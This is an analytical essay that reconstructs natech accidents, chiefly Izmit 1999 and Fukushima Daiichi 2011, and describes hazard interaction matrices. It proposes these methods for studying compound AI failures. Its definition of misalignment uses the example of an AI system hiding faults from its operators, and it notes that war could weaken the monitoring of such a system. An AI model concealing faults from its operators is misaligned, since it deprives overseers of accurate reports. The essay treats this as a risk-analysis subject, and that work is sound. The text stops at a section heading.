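# Natech and multi-hazard interaction analysis as a template for compound AI failures

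## Natech accidents and the question they raise for AI

A natech accident is a technological accident, such as a fire, explosion or release of hazardous material, that a natural hazard sets off. The word joins "natural" and "technological". Examples include a fuel spill from a tank broken open by a flood and the 2011 meltdown at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which a tsunami caused. The definition in *Natech*, an entry by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, goes back to a 1994 paper by Showalter and Myers on natural disasters that released oil, chemicals or radioactive material in the United States during the 1980s.

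Natural hazards of any kind and size can start a natech accident, according to *Natech Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2017) from UNISDR (now UNDRR). Use of the term is also widening. Science News' *Technology and natural hazards clash to create 'natech' disasters* applies it to a Californian wildfire that melted water pipes and may have contaminated drinking water with benzene, which causes cancer. Regulators have addressed natech risk piecemeal, usually after an accident. Japan revised its law on petroleum facilities after an earthquake started several refinery fires in 2003, and since 2012 the European Union has required operators of hazardous sites to cover natural hazards in their safety reports.

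Engineers now have methods for reconstructing natech accidents, charting which hazards affect which, and estimating how often the combinations will occur. AI safety faces a similar problem, because an AI system could go wrong during a war or while someone is abusing it, and the combination could do more harm than either problem alone. It is an open question whether the engineers' methods would help with AI, and answering it requires some knowledge of how natech accidents unfold.

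### Kocaeli, 1999

At 03:02 on 17 August 1999, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck the industrial region around Izmit Bay in north-western Turkey and killed about 17,500 people. *The natech events during the 17 August 1999 Kocaeli earthquake* (Girgin, 2011) reconstructs what happened at two plants on the bay. Its account of the first plant relies mainly on interviews with safety managers who were on site during the accident.

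Three fires broke out almost at once at the TUPRAS oil refinery. In a warehouse, chemicals fell from the shelves and ignited, and the crew put that fire out within half an hour. A second fire started when a 115-metre stack collapsed onto a crude-oil unit and a pipe rack, breaking 63 pipes. The third was in the tank farm, where four tanks of naphtha (a light, flammable petroleum product) had roofs that floated on the liquid. The shaking banged the roofs against the tank walls until sparks lit the naphtha.

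The national grid had failed, and the earthquake had also wrecked the pipelines and damaged the pumping stations that brought all the refinery's water from a lake. Firefighters had only the water stored on site, some of which had spilled from open tanks, and lower-capacity diesel pumps to move it. Even so, they extinguished two of the four naphtha tanks and had the others under control when a flange at the base of one gave way. Burning naphtha spread along an open ditch to more tanks. After sixteen hours the crews withdrew, and the authorities evacuated everyone within five kilometres, which stopped the search for survivors in the rubble there. The fire burned for five days, and it took foreign help to put it out.

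Across the bay, the earthquake damaged three storage tanks at AKSA, a maker of acrylic fibre, and about 6,500 tonnes of acrylonitrile escaped into the air, the sea and the groundwater. Acrylonitrile is toxic and highly flammable. The concrete dikes around the tanks, built to catch a spill, had cracked. The vapour-suppression system had no water pressure because the water pipes had broken. The emergency generator was close to the tanks and not explosion-proof, so nobody could run it in the flammable vapour. Local people were doing most of the rescue work, and many fell ill from the fumes. The hospitals, already full of earthquake casualties, could not treat them properly.

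Both companies had emergency plans, equipment and trained staff, and both were known to comply with national safety rules. But Girgin explains that their plans covered accidents during normal operation and assumed that outside power and supplies would be available. He cites Steinberg and Cruz's survey of 19 industrial sites in the region, which found that all had lost electricity, lost water or water pressure, and run short of staff.

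### Katrina and Rita, 2005

Hurricane Katrina made landfall in Louisiana on 29 August 2005, and Hurricane Rita followed on 24 September. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* describes tens of thousands of drums, tanks and other containers of oil and chemicals scattered along the coast. The worst known spill came from a storage tank at Murphy Oil's refinery near New Orleans. Floodwater released about a million gallons of oil, which stained 1,700 homes, according to ENN's *Oil Spills from Hurricanes Staining the Coast*, a news report from the time.

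Counts of the releases vary because they differ in scope. Santella, Steinberg and Sengul (2010), in *Petroleum and Hazardous Material Releases from Industrial Facilities Associated with Hurricane Katrina*, found over 200 onshore. NOAA reports nearly 300 from pipelines and facilities across southeast Louisiana. A newspaper's review of federal data, carried by ENN, found at least 595 for the two storms together. Storm surge caused most of the petroleum releases, and the most common mechanism was storage tank failure.

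There were fewer chemical releases, and Santella and colleagues link many of them to flaring, which is burning off gas when a plant starts up, shuts down or malfunctions. Protective action can therefore add to the harm. This also happened at Izmit, where most of the pollution in the bay came from oily firefighting runoff.

### What makes these accidents different, and how common they are

An ordinary industrial accident starts in one place, in a plant whose other systems still work and whose neighbours can send help. In a Natech accident, a single earthquake or flood can break open many tanks at many sites and also destroy the safeguards, meaning any equipment, procedures or people intended to prevent an accident or limit its harm. UNISDR calls it a misconception that measures against conventional accidents are enough, since the event that breaks the tank may also disable the alarms, the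 dikes, and the power and water that firefighters need. Fire crews, police and hospitals are already busy with the natural disaster. Residents may be unable to shelter because their houses have cracked, or unwilling to leave because relatives are trapped under the debris.

Natech accidents are a small minority of recorded accidents. In a later paper, Santella attributes between 1 and 7% of the hazardous releases reported to US federal authorities each year to natural hazards, and finds that the share rose between 1990 and 2019. The figure is rough, and many of the events included are minor. The main federal register of spills relies on voluntary calls from the public, and Ricci, Casson Moreno and Cozzani (2021), in *A comprehensive analysis of the occurrence of Natech events*, warn that the information is not always accurate or verified. Their own dataset draws on six accident databases,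 excludes the nuclear industry, and contains 9,100 natech events over 70 years, 86% of them triggered by weather.

Natech accidents can be a small share of all accidents but a large share of the severe ones at an exposed site. Ricci and colleagues put the frequency of a major hurricane on the southern coast of the United States at about 2 in 100 per year, while the tolerable frequency for a severe technological accident is usually below 1 in 100,000 per year. The hurricane frequency is 2,000 times higher, so if one in 2,000 such hurricanes caused a severe accident at a given plant, hurricanes alone would bring the plant to the tolerable limit.

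### The order of a risk analysis

Analysts assess natech risk in four steps: hazard, exposure, damage and consequence. They first ask whether the site lies in a natural-hazard zone and how severe an event to expect there. Much can go wrong at this step. Girgin reports that a 1976 study for the Izmit refinery estimated that a magnitude 7.5 earthquake would occur once in 125 years, but put the expected maximum over the 50-year life of new tanks at magnitude 6.5 to 7.0. If such earthquakes strike independently at a constant rate, the study's figures imply about a one-in-three chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within a tank's life, so preparing only for the expected maximum meant leaving out a fairly likely event.

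The next step is to identify exposure, meaning which equipment, people and neighbouring sites the hazard would reach. Tanks with floating roofs deserve early attention because they are vulnerable and usually hold a lot of flammable liquid. To assess damage, analysts need the fragility of each component and safeguard, which is the probability that it fails at a given hazard intensity. They need this before they can estimate the consequences, meaning where the released material goes and whom it harms. Many analyses stop before estimating consequences. According to UNISDR, the few natech "risk maps" that existed in 2017 mostly just laid industrial sites over hazard zones, which covers the first two steps but not damage or consequences.

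### How one hazard can affect another

Several terms describe how hazards combine, and one imaginary plant can illustrate all of them. The plant stands beside a river and stores flammable solvent in two tanks, with a concrete dike around them to catch leaks. It gets its power from the grid, has a backup generator next to the tanks, and needs electricity to pump water onto a fire.

*Triggering* means that one hazard directly causes another, as when an earthquake snaps a pipe and solvent pours out. *Increased probability* is a weaker relation, in which one hazard makes another more likely without directly causing it. For example, a drought dries the scrub outside the fence and makes a wildfire more likely, though none may start. *Amplification* means that one hazard increases the harm from another, often by weakening safeguards. If the earthquake also cracks the dike, a leak that would have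 stayed on site reaches the river.

A *cascade* is a chain in which each failure helps cause the next. For example, vapour from the leak drifts over the generator, so the operators dare not start it. The pumps stay off, and a small fire at one tank grows until the other tank fails too. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause makes several components or safeguards fail together. The shaking brings down the power line and also throws the generator off its mountings, so the plant loses both supplies although neither loss caused the other. Moving the generator away from the tanks would break the cascade, but protecting it from the shaking would require stronger mountings.

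A *shared driver* is a background condition that makes several hazards more likely at once. Suppose the owner, pressed by cheaper competitors, postpones tank inspections and cuts the night shift. Operator mistakes and leaks from corrosion both become more likely, because of a decision that a diagram of the pipes would not show.

UNDRR cautions that events close together in space or time do not necessarily cause or amplify each other. A corroded valve that fails during a thunderstorm may have been about to fail anyway, so an analyst who claims that two events interacted has to show how.

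### From chemical plants to AI

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or operators did not intend. For example, a system assigned to keep a service running would be misaligned if it hid faults from its operators to do so. *Misuse* means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The system may be doing exactly what its user wants, as when it writes malicious software for a criminal.

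A *compound AI failure* is harm in which misalignment coincides with misuse or armed conflict and at least one affects the other. For example, a war could draw away the engineers who monitor an AI system, so that its misaligned behaviour goes unnoticed for longer. This would be amplification, much as at Izmit, where the earthquake left the fire crews short of water. Rivalry between states could be a shared driver if it both raised the risk of war and hurried poorly tested AI systems into service. A misaligned system in a country at war would not count unless the war or the misalignment affected the other.

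A search of preprints found no work that applies natech methods to AI by name, though it could have missed articles in engineering journals. The closest match is *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters* (Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao, 2025), which sorts disasters into natural, human-caused, technological and AI-caused, and lists their combinations. It defines natech in a footnote, and in one of its hypothetical cases an earthquake damages a power grid while the AI system that manages the grid malfunctions. The paper classes war as a human-caused disaster, but its example of a combined human-caused and AI-caused disaster involves biased data and misleading information during disaster response rather than misalignment in wartime. It classifies disasters and discusses ethics but gives no method for estimating how likely or severe a combination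 would be.

Other writers have borrowed from neighbouring fields. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews techniques from other safety-critical industries for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts a method best known from nuclear engineering. Girgin, Necci and Krausmann (2019), in *Dealing with cascading multi-hazard risks in national risk assessment*, suggest that guidance on natech risk can improve the assessment of other cascading risks. This is somewhat encouraging, but it isn't evidence about AI, and applying natech analysis to AI remains a proposal.

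A natech method carries over to AI if analysts can obtain its inputs for AI, if its assumptions hold there, and if its output could change a decision. The inputs need not be perfect, because natech analysts don't have perfect inputs either. UNISDR lists missing data on equipment vulnerability among the field's main gaps. A defensible range would be enough, provided someone could produce it. The assumptions may be harder to meet, because a human attacker can study a system's preparations and plan around them, whereas the strength of an earthquake does not depend on how well a refinery has prepared.

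The requirement about decisions responds to a known weakness of work on AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are difficult to use directly for ranking mitigations, setting risk thresholds or comparing policies. The Izmit refinery provides an example of a usable output. After 1999, its managers wrote a disaster plan around two scenarios, one with fires in four places at once and the other with a fire in one of the largest tanks and little water to fight it. They increased the firewater supply fivefold, put foam systems on the tanks and bought portable pumps that could draw from the sea, all without needing an exact probability for the next earthquake.

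## Reconstructing a compound accident at Fukushima Daiichi

Analysts have to work out what happened in real accidents before they can chart which hazards affect which others or estimate how often they combine. They put the events in order, work out what caused each one, and check their explanation against plants that survived the same hazard. Fukushima Daiichi suits this kind of analysis unusually well. Japan's parliament, its government, an independent group and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), each investigated the accident, and three other nuclear plants on the same coast went through the same earthquake and tsunami.

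The tsunami killed far more people than the nuclear accident. Raskob, Dechy and colleagues (2020), in *Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011*, put the deaths from the tsunami at about 18,500 and report no early radiation injuries among workers or the public. But authorities ordered about 150,000 people to evacuate because of the plant, and 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died from complications of the move.

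### Why a reactor needs power after it shuts down

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium nuclei. Control rods can stop the splitting, but the fragments left in the fuel are unstable and keep giving off radiation and heat, some for thirty years or more (Okamoto, 2021, *Discussion on Station Blackout*). This *decay heat* is strongest just after shutdown and fades with time. Unless something carries it away, the cooling water boils off, the fuel overheats and melts, and hot metal in the fuel reacts with steam to make hydrogen, which can explode.

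Removing the heat requires pumps, most of which run on alternating current (AC) from the grid or diesel generators. Instruments and many valves need direct current (DC), which batteries can supply. A *station blackout* is the loss of all AC power, and the designers of Fukushima Daiichi expected each unit to withstand one for eight hours on its batteries.

Some of the cooling systems could work during that time without AC pumps. In Unit 1, an isolation condenser passed steam from the reactor through tubes in a tank of cold water, and the condensed water ran back into the reactor by gravity. In the other units, steam from the reactor drove a small turbine that pumped water into the reactor. The operators still needed battery power to control either system and to see whether it was working.

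### The sequence from 11 to 15 March 2011

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a chronology of the accident in 2015. It begins at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's east coast. Units 1, 2 and 3 were at full power and shut down automatically. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already offline for refuelling and maintenance. The shaking damaged the plant's switchyard, a substation and the power lines, so the plant lost all outside power at once. This was a common-cause failure, but it was not yet dangerous because the diesel generators started in all six units.

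The earthquake also triggered the tsunami. The first wave arrived about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls, built for 5.5 metres, held it back. The second came ten minutes after that, reached 14 to 15 metres and poured over the walls. It wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore, which cooled most of the diesel generators, and flooded the buildings that housed the generators and their switchgear. Two air-cooled generators, which did not need the pumps, seem to have stayed dry, but the water ruined the basement equipment that connected them to the plant.

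Units 1 to 5 had now lost all AC power, and within 15 minutes Units 1, 2 and 4 had lost their DC power too. The IAEA traces all these losses to the flooding. They were therefore a common-cause failure of supplies that were supposed to back one another up.

The failures at each reactor then cascaded, as lost power led to lost cooling, then to damaged fuel, then to hydrogen. Unit 1 went through this sequence first. Its operators had been switching the isolation condenser on and off, which the IAEA says followed their procedures for keeping the reactor from cooling too fast. The condenser was off when the wave arrived, and they could not get it working again.

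A safety feature may have helped disable the condenser. A circuit monitored the condenser's pipes for a rupture and, if it lost DC power, closed the valves as though a pipe had burst. The valves inside the containment, the vessel that encloses the reactor, needed AC power to move, so whether they shut depended on which supply failed first. The IAEA believes they closed. Japan's present regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, judged in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) that the inner valves of one loop had stayed open, but could not establish the position of those in the other loop.

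The loss of instruments then led managers to focus on the wrong reactor. Unable to read the water level in Unit 2, they assumed the worst and predicted that its fuel would be above the water by about 21:40. The Prime Minister ordered everyone within three kilometres to leave. Unit 2's steam-driven pump was running, but nobody could confirm this until nearly 03:00. Unit 1's fuel had been heating up since the tsunami, but the first clear sign of this came shortly before 22:00, when a team entered its reactor building and met high radiation. The flood had amplified the loss of cooling by cutting off the readings operators needed to manage it.

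The earthquake and tsunami kept making the accident worse after the water receded. Rubble, aftershocks and new tsunami warnings delayed work on site. The first power truck took nearly six hours to arrive. The operators also waited to vent steam from Unit 1's containment until they knew that residents of a nearby town had left, and damaged roads and communications made evacuation harder.

By 15:30 on 12 March, almost 24 hours into the blackout, crews had used a power truck and an undamaged transformer to restore a low-voltage supply for Unit 1, and had laid a line to pump in seawater. At 15:36, hydrogen that had escaped from the damaged core exploded in the Unit 1 reactor building. The blast wrecked the power connection and the seawater line before anyone could use them, and scattered radioactive rubble that slowed the repairs. Seawater did not reach the reactor until 19:04. The explosion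 was another step in the cascade within Unit 1. It also amplified the accident at Unit 2 by destroying a safeguard, the power supply that crews were about to finish connecting there.

Unit 3 lasted longer because it still had battery power. Its steam-driven pump stopped on 12 March after more than 20 hours, and an emergency pump took over. Early the next morning the operators feared that the emergency pump's turbine would break and release radioactive steam, so they turned it off. They planned to use a fire pump instead, which worked only at low pressure. But the relief valves would not open, the pressure rose too high for the fire pump, and cooling stopped. Workers collected batteries from cars to operate the valves, and water began to flow again at 09:25.

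It was too late to save the fuel. The Unit 3 reactor building exploded at 11:01 on 14 March. In another case of amplification, the blast damaged fire engines and hoses and disabled the vent line that crews had prepared for Unit 2. About two hours later, Unit 2's pump appeared to fail. Crews got seawater into the reactor that evening but never managed to vent the containment, and Unit 2's fuel melted as well.

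Shortly after 06:00 on 15 March the Unit 4 building exploded, although its reactor had been offline since before the earthquake. People feared for the spent fuel in its pool until the next day, when a helicopter crew saw that water still covered it. The Nuclear Regulation Authority later concluded that at least 400 kilograms of hydrogen from Unit 3 had caused the explosion. The accident had cascaded from one reactor to another because the two units shared an exhaust stack, which let the gas flow backwards through a ventilation system into Unit 4.

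At about the same time as Unit 4's explosion, a pressure reading in Unit 2 dropped, and staff inferred that its containment had burst. About 650 workers left for another plant that morning, and only 50 to 70 stayed. *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016), a review by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, attributes the drop to an apparent sensor failure. The IAEA thinks Unit 2's containment did fail at some point, but the timing of the reading was misleading. UNDRR's caution about events that merely coincide therefore applies within an accident too. An analyst who relied on timing alone would have inferred a causal link between Unit 4's explosion and Unit 2's pressure reading that probably did not exist.

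### The reactors that survived

To determine which link in a sequence of events was decisive, an analyst needs to compare it with cases in which some of the links were missing. Okamoto, a nuclear engineer at the University of Tokyo, compared the power supplies at all four plants, and the table draws mainly on his account.

| Plant or unit | Wave | Before the earthquake | Power left after the tsunami | Core damage |
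|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi 1 and 2 | 14 m | Full power | None | Yes |
| Fukushima Daiichi 3 | 14 m | Full power | Batteries, until they ran down | Yes |
| Fukushima Daiichi 5 | 14 m | Offline | Batteries, then a cable from Unit 6 | No |
| Fukushima Daiichi 6 | 14 m | Offline | One air-cooled diesel | No |
| Fukushima Daini (four units) | 7 m | Full power | One grid connection, some diesels | No |
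| Onagawa (three units) | 13 m | Two at full power, one starting up | One grid connection, most diesels | No |
| Tokai Daini (one unit) | 6 m | Full power | Two of three diesels | No |

Like Fukushima Daiichi, Tokai Daini lost all grid power. Water also leaked in and disabled a pump that cooled one of its three diesel generators, but the other two kept the reactor safe. The earthquake's damage to the power lines would therefore not have caused a meltdown at Fukushima Daiichi without the flood.

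The tsunami disabled most of the seawater pumps at Fukushima Daini, so the plant could not remove heat in the normal way. All four of its reactors had been running at full power, so, like Units 1 to 3 at Daiichi, they were still producing a lot of decay heat. But the instruments still worked, and the operators could lower the pressure and pump in water from other sources until they restored normal cooling three days later. Evidently a plant could survive for some days without its seawater pumps if it had electricity. The comparison with Daiichi is imperfect, because the wave at Daini was only half as high and did less damage of every kind.

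The same wave hit Units 5 and 6 at Daiichi. Unit 6 kept one air-cooled diesel generator, in a separate building on higher ground, and the unit's switchgear stayed dry. Two other units at Daiichi also had air-cooled diesels, but their switchgear flooded, so air cooling alone did not save Unit 6. The whole path from the generator to the pumps had to survive. Engineers had installed cables between pairs of units almost a decade earlier, which allowed Unit 6 to start supplying power to Unit 5 on 12 March. No such cable ran from Units 5 and 6 to Units 1 to 4.

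Units 3 and 5 both lost AC power and kept their batteries, but comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in outcome came from Unit 5's borrowed power and how much from its extra time. Unit 5 could use the borrowed power to recharge its batteries, while Unit 3 could not recharge its own. Unit 5 had also been offline for some time and produced much less decay heat, so its operators could safely take until 05:30 on 14 March, almost 62 hours into the blackout, to get water into the reactor. Unit 3's fuel would not have lasted that long.

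At Onagawa the wave was nearly as high as at Daiichi, and the earthquake had lowered the ground by a metre, but the site was still about a metre above the water. The wave's height relative to the equipment mattered, not its height alone. Although the site stayed above the water, some came in through trenches and disabled two emergency diesels. Siu and colleagues take this as a warning against studying only the floods that overtop a site, since a smaller flood can be dangerous when combined with a leaky barrier and a damaged grid.

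The comparisons suggest that the decisive link was the flood's simultaneous damage to diesels, switchgear and batteries. Protecting any one of these would have helped. Okamoto considers the batteries most important, calling them "the last bastion", because valves and instruments need little power and even a small supply can provide more time.

### What the earlier analysis had missed

TEPCO designed the plant in the 1960s for a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres, the height that a wave from the 1960 Chilean earthquake had reached at a nearby port. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for reassessing tsunami heights. The method relied on historical records, which contained no tsunami-generating earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, so it assumed that none would occur there. In 2009 TEPCO revised its estimate to 6.1 metres using newer data on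 the seabed and tides, and raised some pump motors.

Between 2007 and 2009, TEPCO also made a trial calculation with a model from a government research body that did allow for earthquakes off Fukushima. In the calculation, a magnitude 8.3 earthquake there produced a wave of around 15 metres, enough to flood the main buildings. TEPCO and the then regulator decided the result needed more study, and TEPCO and other power companies asked the engineering society to review the model. The review was still under way in March 2011. According to the IAEA, TEPCO took no interim measures and the regulator did not require any.

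So the right wave height was available, as one estimate among several. Siu and colleagues warn that knowing the outcome can distort an investigation, and it is easy to give that estimate too much credit now. Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, but this is only a partial defence, because a magnitude 8.3 earthquake was enough to produce that wave height in the trial calculation. While experts disagreed about the model, the plant in effect went on operating as though the higher estimate had no chance of being right. Watertight compartments for the diesels and switchgear would have been a reasonable hedge, and they could have been built without settling the seismology. Siu and colleagues also warn more generally against screening out hazards too early.

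Siu and colleagues found that the accident procedures assumed an accident at only one unit, AC power that was available or would soon return, and working batteries and communications. The tsunami made all of these assumptions false within minutes. The operators of Units 1, 2 and 4 had no instructions for losing both AC and DC power. Japan's national plans also treated nuclear emergencies and natural disasters separately, with nothing to coordinate the two responses if both happened at once. The centre meant to direct the local response was five kilometres from the plant, in the area the earthquake had damaged, and its staff had to abandon it within days because of radiation.

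These assumptions were reasonable for an ordinary accident, as the Izmit refinery's plan was for an ordinary fire. They failed together for the same reason the equipment did. An analyst who looked only at machinery would have missed this because the assumptions were written in documents.

The response also showed that the standard methods were of little use for analysing human behaviour under such conditions. Human reliability specialists had concentrated on decisions inside the control room, but much of the work at Fukushima took place outside it. People had to find valves in dark, radioactive buildings and write the instructions as they went. Managers had to choose which reactor to save first, often using information that was hours old. They also had to deal with interventions from headquarters and the Prime Minister's office that were sometimes based on mistakes.

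People changed the course of the accident for better and for worse. At Unit 3 the site superintendent interpreted a telephone message about using fresh water as an order and delayed pumping in seawater. At Unit 1 he kept pumping seawater after a TEPCO executive asked him to stop. No procedure covered improvised measures such as the car batteries. Siu and colleagues think that current methods can represent such behaviour in broad terms, but that analysts lack guidance on how. A model that assigns people a fixed probability of error would leave out most of what they did.

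Analysts also overlooked how long an accident can last, typically ending their simulations 48 to 72 hours after the initiating event. At Fukushima Daiichi, Unit 2's core damage began more than 72 hours after the earthquake, radioactive releases were still occurring after 96 hours, and grid power did not return to any of the damaged units for nine days. A long accident gives people more chances to make repairs and outside help more time to arrive, but it also exhausts the staff and leaves more time for a second explosion or for a pump to wear out. Which effect is larger depends on the accident, and a simulation that stops early includes neither.

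According to Siu and colleagues, studies from before 2011 had described the basic course of a blackout, from lost cooling to melted fuel, reasonably well. But analysts had mostly left out how the reactors, the damaged region and the people would affect one another. TEPCO has since changed its preparations, and its *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Accident* describes power trucks parked on high ground and drills for simultaneous failures at several plants.

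### Whether the earthquake had already damaged Unit 1

NAIIC, the commission appointed by Japan's parliament, was not convinced that the tsunami alone caused the loss of cooling described above. It reported in 2012 that the earthquake might have cracked a pipe in Unit 1 and started a small leak of cooling water before the wave arrived. WISE International, a campaign group, went further and wrote that there was mounting evidence of severe damage to the reactors before the tsunami.

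Seawalls, watertight doors and higher ground address the problem if the flood was the cause, but not if the shaking alone was enough. In that case, reactors far from any coast could have the same weakness. The commission also noted that TEPCO had done very little of the checking and reinforcement needed to meet newer earthquake standards. The Nuclear Regulation Authority agreed, but replied that this showed only that damage was possible, not that any had happened. It then went through the commission's specific points.

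The commission had argued that a small leak could go unnoticed and drain tens of tonnes of water in ten hours. The regulator found no sign of a leak in the plant data recorded between the earthquake and the tsunami. It calculated from the containment pressure that any leak too small to show up would have released at most 2.3 tonnes in ten hours, from a reactor that held about 205 cubic metres of water.

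One of Unit 1's two emergency power systems failed a minute or two before the other, and the commission doubted that the tsunami had reached it by then. The regulator obtained new data from a recorder at the plant, which showed that the first system failed between 15:35:59 and 15:36:59, roughly when water entered the building. An inspection found that its switchgear stood where water would reach it sooner than the other system's.

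Workers had seen water pouring out on the fourth floor just after the earthquake. The commission did not believe it came from the spent fuel pool on the floor above. But after inspecting the site, the regulator concluded that the shaking had made the pool slosh over into an overflow chamber, and that the water had sprayed out through gaps between the panels.

Finally, no operator remembered hearing Unit 1's relief valves open, and the commission took this as a hint that a leak had kept the pressure down. The regulator pointed out that the isolation condenser was controlling the pressure before the tsunami, so the valves did not need to open. For the period after the tsunami, it simulated a leak large enough to keep them shut, and the simulated pressure fell far below what workers measured 5.4 hours after the earthquake.

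The evidence for flooding is strongest for the power supply, where the recorder data and the position of the switchgear both support it. The IAEA found no indication of notable earthquake damage to safety equipment, even though the shaking had exceeded the design estimates. The evidence is weaker for the condenser. TEPCO says the operators stopped it to stay within a limit on cooling speed, but several operators told the commission that they were checking for a leak because the pressure was falling quickly. The regulator asked to read their testimony, but the parliamentary library refused to release it. A tiny leak therefore remains possible, but it is unlikely to have caused the meltdown.

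The dispute shows how much a reconstruction depends on which evidence survives. One recorder with a reliable clock did more to settle the power question than years of argument about when the wave arrived. Investigators of a compound AI failure would need similar evidence, such as time-stamped logs that neither the AI system nor an attacker could alter. They would also need a comparable system that went through the same war or attack without failing, as Onagawa did with the earthquake and tsunami.

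### What one accident shows about frequency

A single accident can prove that a combination of failures is possible and rule out some ways of calculating its probability. Fukushima Daiichi had 13 emergency diesel generators, and the tsunami left only one able to supply power. An analyst who gave each generator a 1-in-100 chance of failing and treated the failures as independent would have calculated a probability of 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> for losing 12 particular generators together. That one flood is enough to show that the failures were not independent, however many accident-free years came before it.

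A single accident gives only a rough estimate of how often such accidents happen. If they occur independently and at a constant rate, the natural estimate is one divided by the number of reactor-years observed. But the standard 95% confidence interval around a count of one runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, so the true rate could plausibly be a fortieth of the estimate or more than five times as high. The analyst must also decide whether to count every reactor in the world or only those on coasts with tsunamis, and whether three melted cores are three events or one. Since the three had the same cause, counting them separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

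Siu and colleagues call using Fukushima directly in core damage statistics "debatable", although they think the accident should remind engineers to treat severe accidents as credible. They also point out that it could easily have gone differently. A slightly higher wave could have flooded Unit 6's diesel, Units 4 to 6 could have been running, or Fukushima Daini could have lost its last grid connection. The grid connection at Daiichi might also have survived, which would have made the accident much milder. One accident is therefore a poor guide to both the typical severity of such accidents and the typical interval between them.

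Near misses add information because they are more common than accidents. In 1999 a storm cut outside power to the Blayais plant in France and then flooded it. In 2001 salty sea fog cut the grid supply to a reactor at Maanshan in Taiwan, and neither of its emergency diesels could deliver power. The blackout lasted about two hours, until the staff connected a spare diesel. Both events involved part of the same sequence of failures as Fukushima. Specialists in nuclear risk paid little attention to Blayais at the time, according to Siu and colleagues.

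*Tsunami PRA and Its Protective Measures at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant* (Souma, Imai et al., 2026) describes how TEPCO's engineers now estimate tsunami risk. They combine estimates of how often waves of each height will arrive with the fragility of the plant's equipment, rather than counting accidents. They can learn from Fukushima what to include in such a model, down to the switchgear in the basement, but they have to get the frequencies from elsewhere.

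## Building a matrix of which hazards affect which

The reconstruction of Fukushima explains one accident. To prepare for others, analysts also have to consider combinations of hazards that have not happened yet. A *hazard interaction matrix* helps them avoid overlooking any. It is a grid that lists the same hazards down the side and across the top. Each cell records whether and how the row's hazard can affect the column's hazard.

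### How Gill and Malamud filled in their grid

Joel Gill and Bruce Malamud, geographers then at King's College London, published a worldwide grid of this kind in *Reviewing and visualizing the interactions of natural hazards* (2014). They listed 21 natural hazards, from earthquakes to asteroid impacts, and considered all 441 ordered pairs. The order matters because a storm can trigger a flood, but a flood does not trigger a storm. The total includes 21 pairs that match a hazard with its own kind, as when an earthquake sets off aftershocks.

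For each pair, they asked whether the first hazard could trigger the second and whether it could make the second more likely. For some pairs, the answer to both was yes. Gill's doctoral thesis, *Increasing the Understanding and Characterisation of Natural Hazard Interactions* (2016), includes this work and explains how they judged the evidence. They searched journals, government reports and the press for a physical mechanism and for recorded cases. If they found few cases, or only reports more than 50 years old, they checked the reliability of those reports more closely. They noted disputes among scientists in footnotes to the grid.

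The matrix shows interactions in 90 of its 441 cells. In 63 of these, the first hazard can both trigger the second and make it more likely. In 15 it can only trigger it, and in 12 it can only make it more likely. Case studies support 74 of the 90 interactions, and the other 16 are included because the mechanism is physically conceivable. For example, a heavy storm might raise the groundwater under a volcano until it meets hot rock and sets off a steam explosion.

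A filled cell therefore means that an interaction is possible, not that it is common, so counting cells can mislead. In the grid, 11 hazards can trigger a volcanic eruption and only 10 can trigger a flood, but other hazards trigger floods far more often than eruptions. Several of the 11 act through groundwater mechanisms like the one just described, and Gill found no examples of many of these. To address this, he and Malamud separately rated the triggering links for likelihood and for how far the two hazards overlap in space.

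Once the grid is complete, an analyst can use it to trace chains of hazards. The storm row has a filled cell in the flood column, the flood row has one in the landslide column, and the landslide row has one in the flood column, because a landslide can block a river. Together, these cells show a cascade from storm to flood to landslide to further flooding.

Any chain of hazards read from the matrix needs checking, because each cell covers every size and type of its hazard. A small flood may undercut a bank and cause a landslide, but that landslide may be too small to block anything. Two filled cells that form a chain show that each step can happen, but they don't show that both can happen in the same sequence of events.

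### Processes that strengthen or weaken a link

*Hazard interactions and interaction networks (cascades) within multi-hazard methodologies* (Gill and Malamud, 2016) added human activities, such as mining and road building, and technological failures, such as dam collapses. It also added a relation that strengthens (*catalysis*) or weakens (*impedance*) the link between two hazards. Paving a city catalyses the link from storms to flooding, because the rain can't soak into the ground. Cutting down a forest can impede the link from eruptions to wildfires.

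Catalysis differs slightly from amplification in that it makes one hazard more likely to lead to another, rather than increasing the harm. The idea is useful to planners because many safeguards work by impedance, which weakens the links between hazards. A city cannot stop a tropical storm, but it can improve its drains or reinforce its slopes so that floods and landslides are less likely to follow.

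The same paper acknowledges that triggering and increased probability are two ends of a continuum. An earthquake makes some slopes collapse within minutes or days and weakens others, which may stand until heavy rain brings them down months later. The earthquake triggered the early landslides and made the later ones more likely. Before the earthquake, an analyst can only say that both kinds are possible, and afterwards it can still be hard to decide which kind a given landslide was.

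Gill and Malamud leave terrorism, arson and "aspects of warfare" outside their groups of hazards, although they note that such acts can start a chain, as when a bomb breaks a dam and causes a flood. Their framework therefore includes malicious acts only as outside causes. A grid for compound AI failures has to treat misuse and war as possible effects as well as causes, so they need columns as well as rows.

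### How much depends on scale and on who fills in the grid

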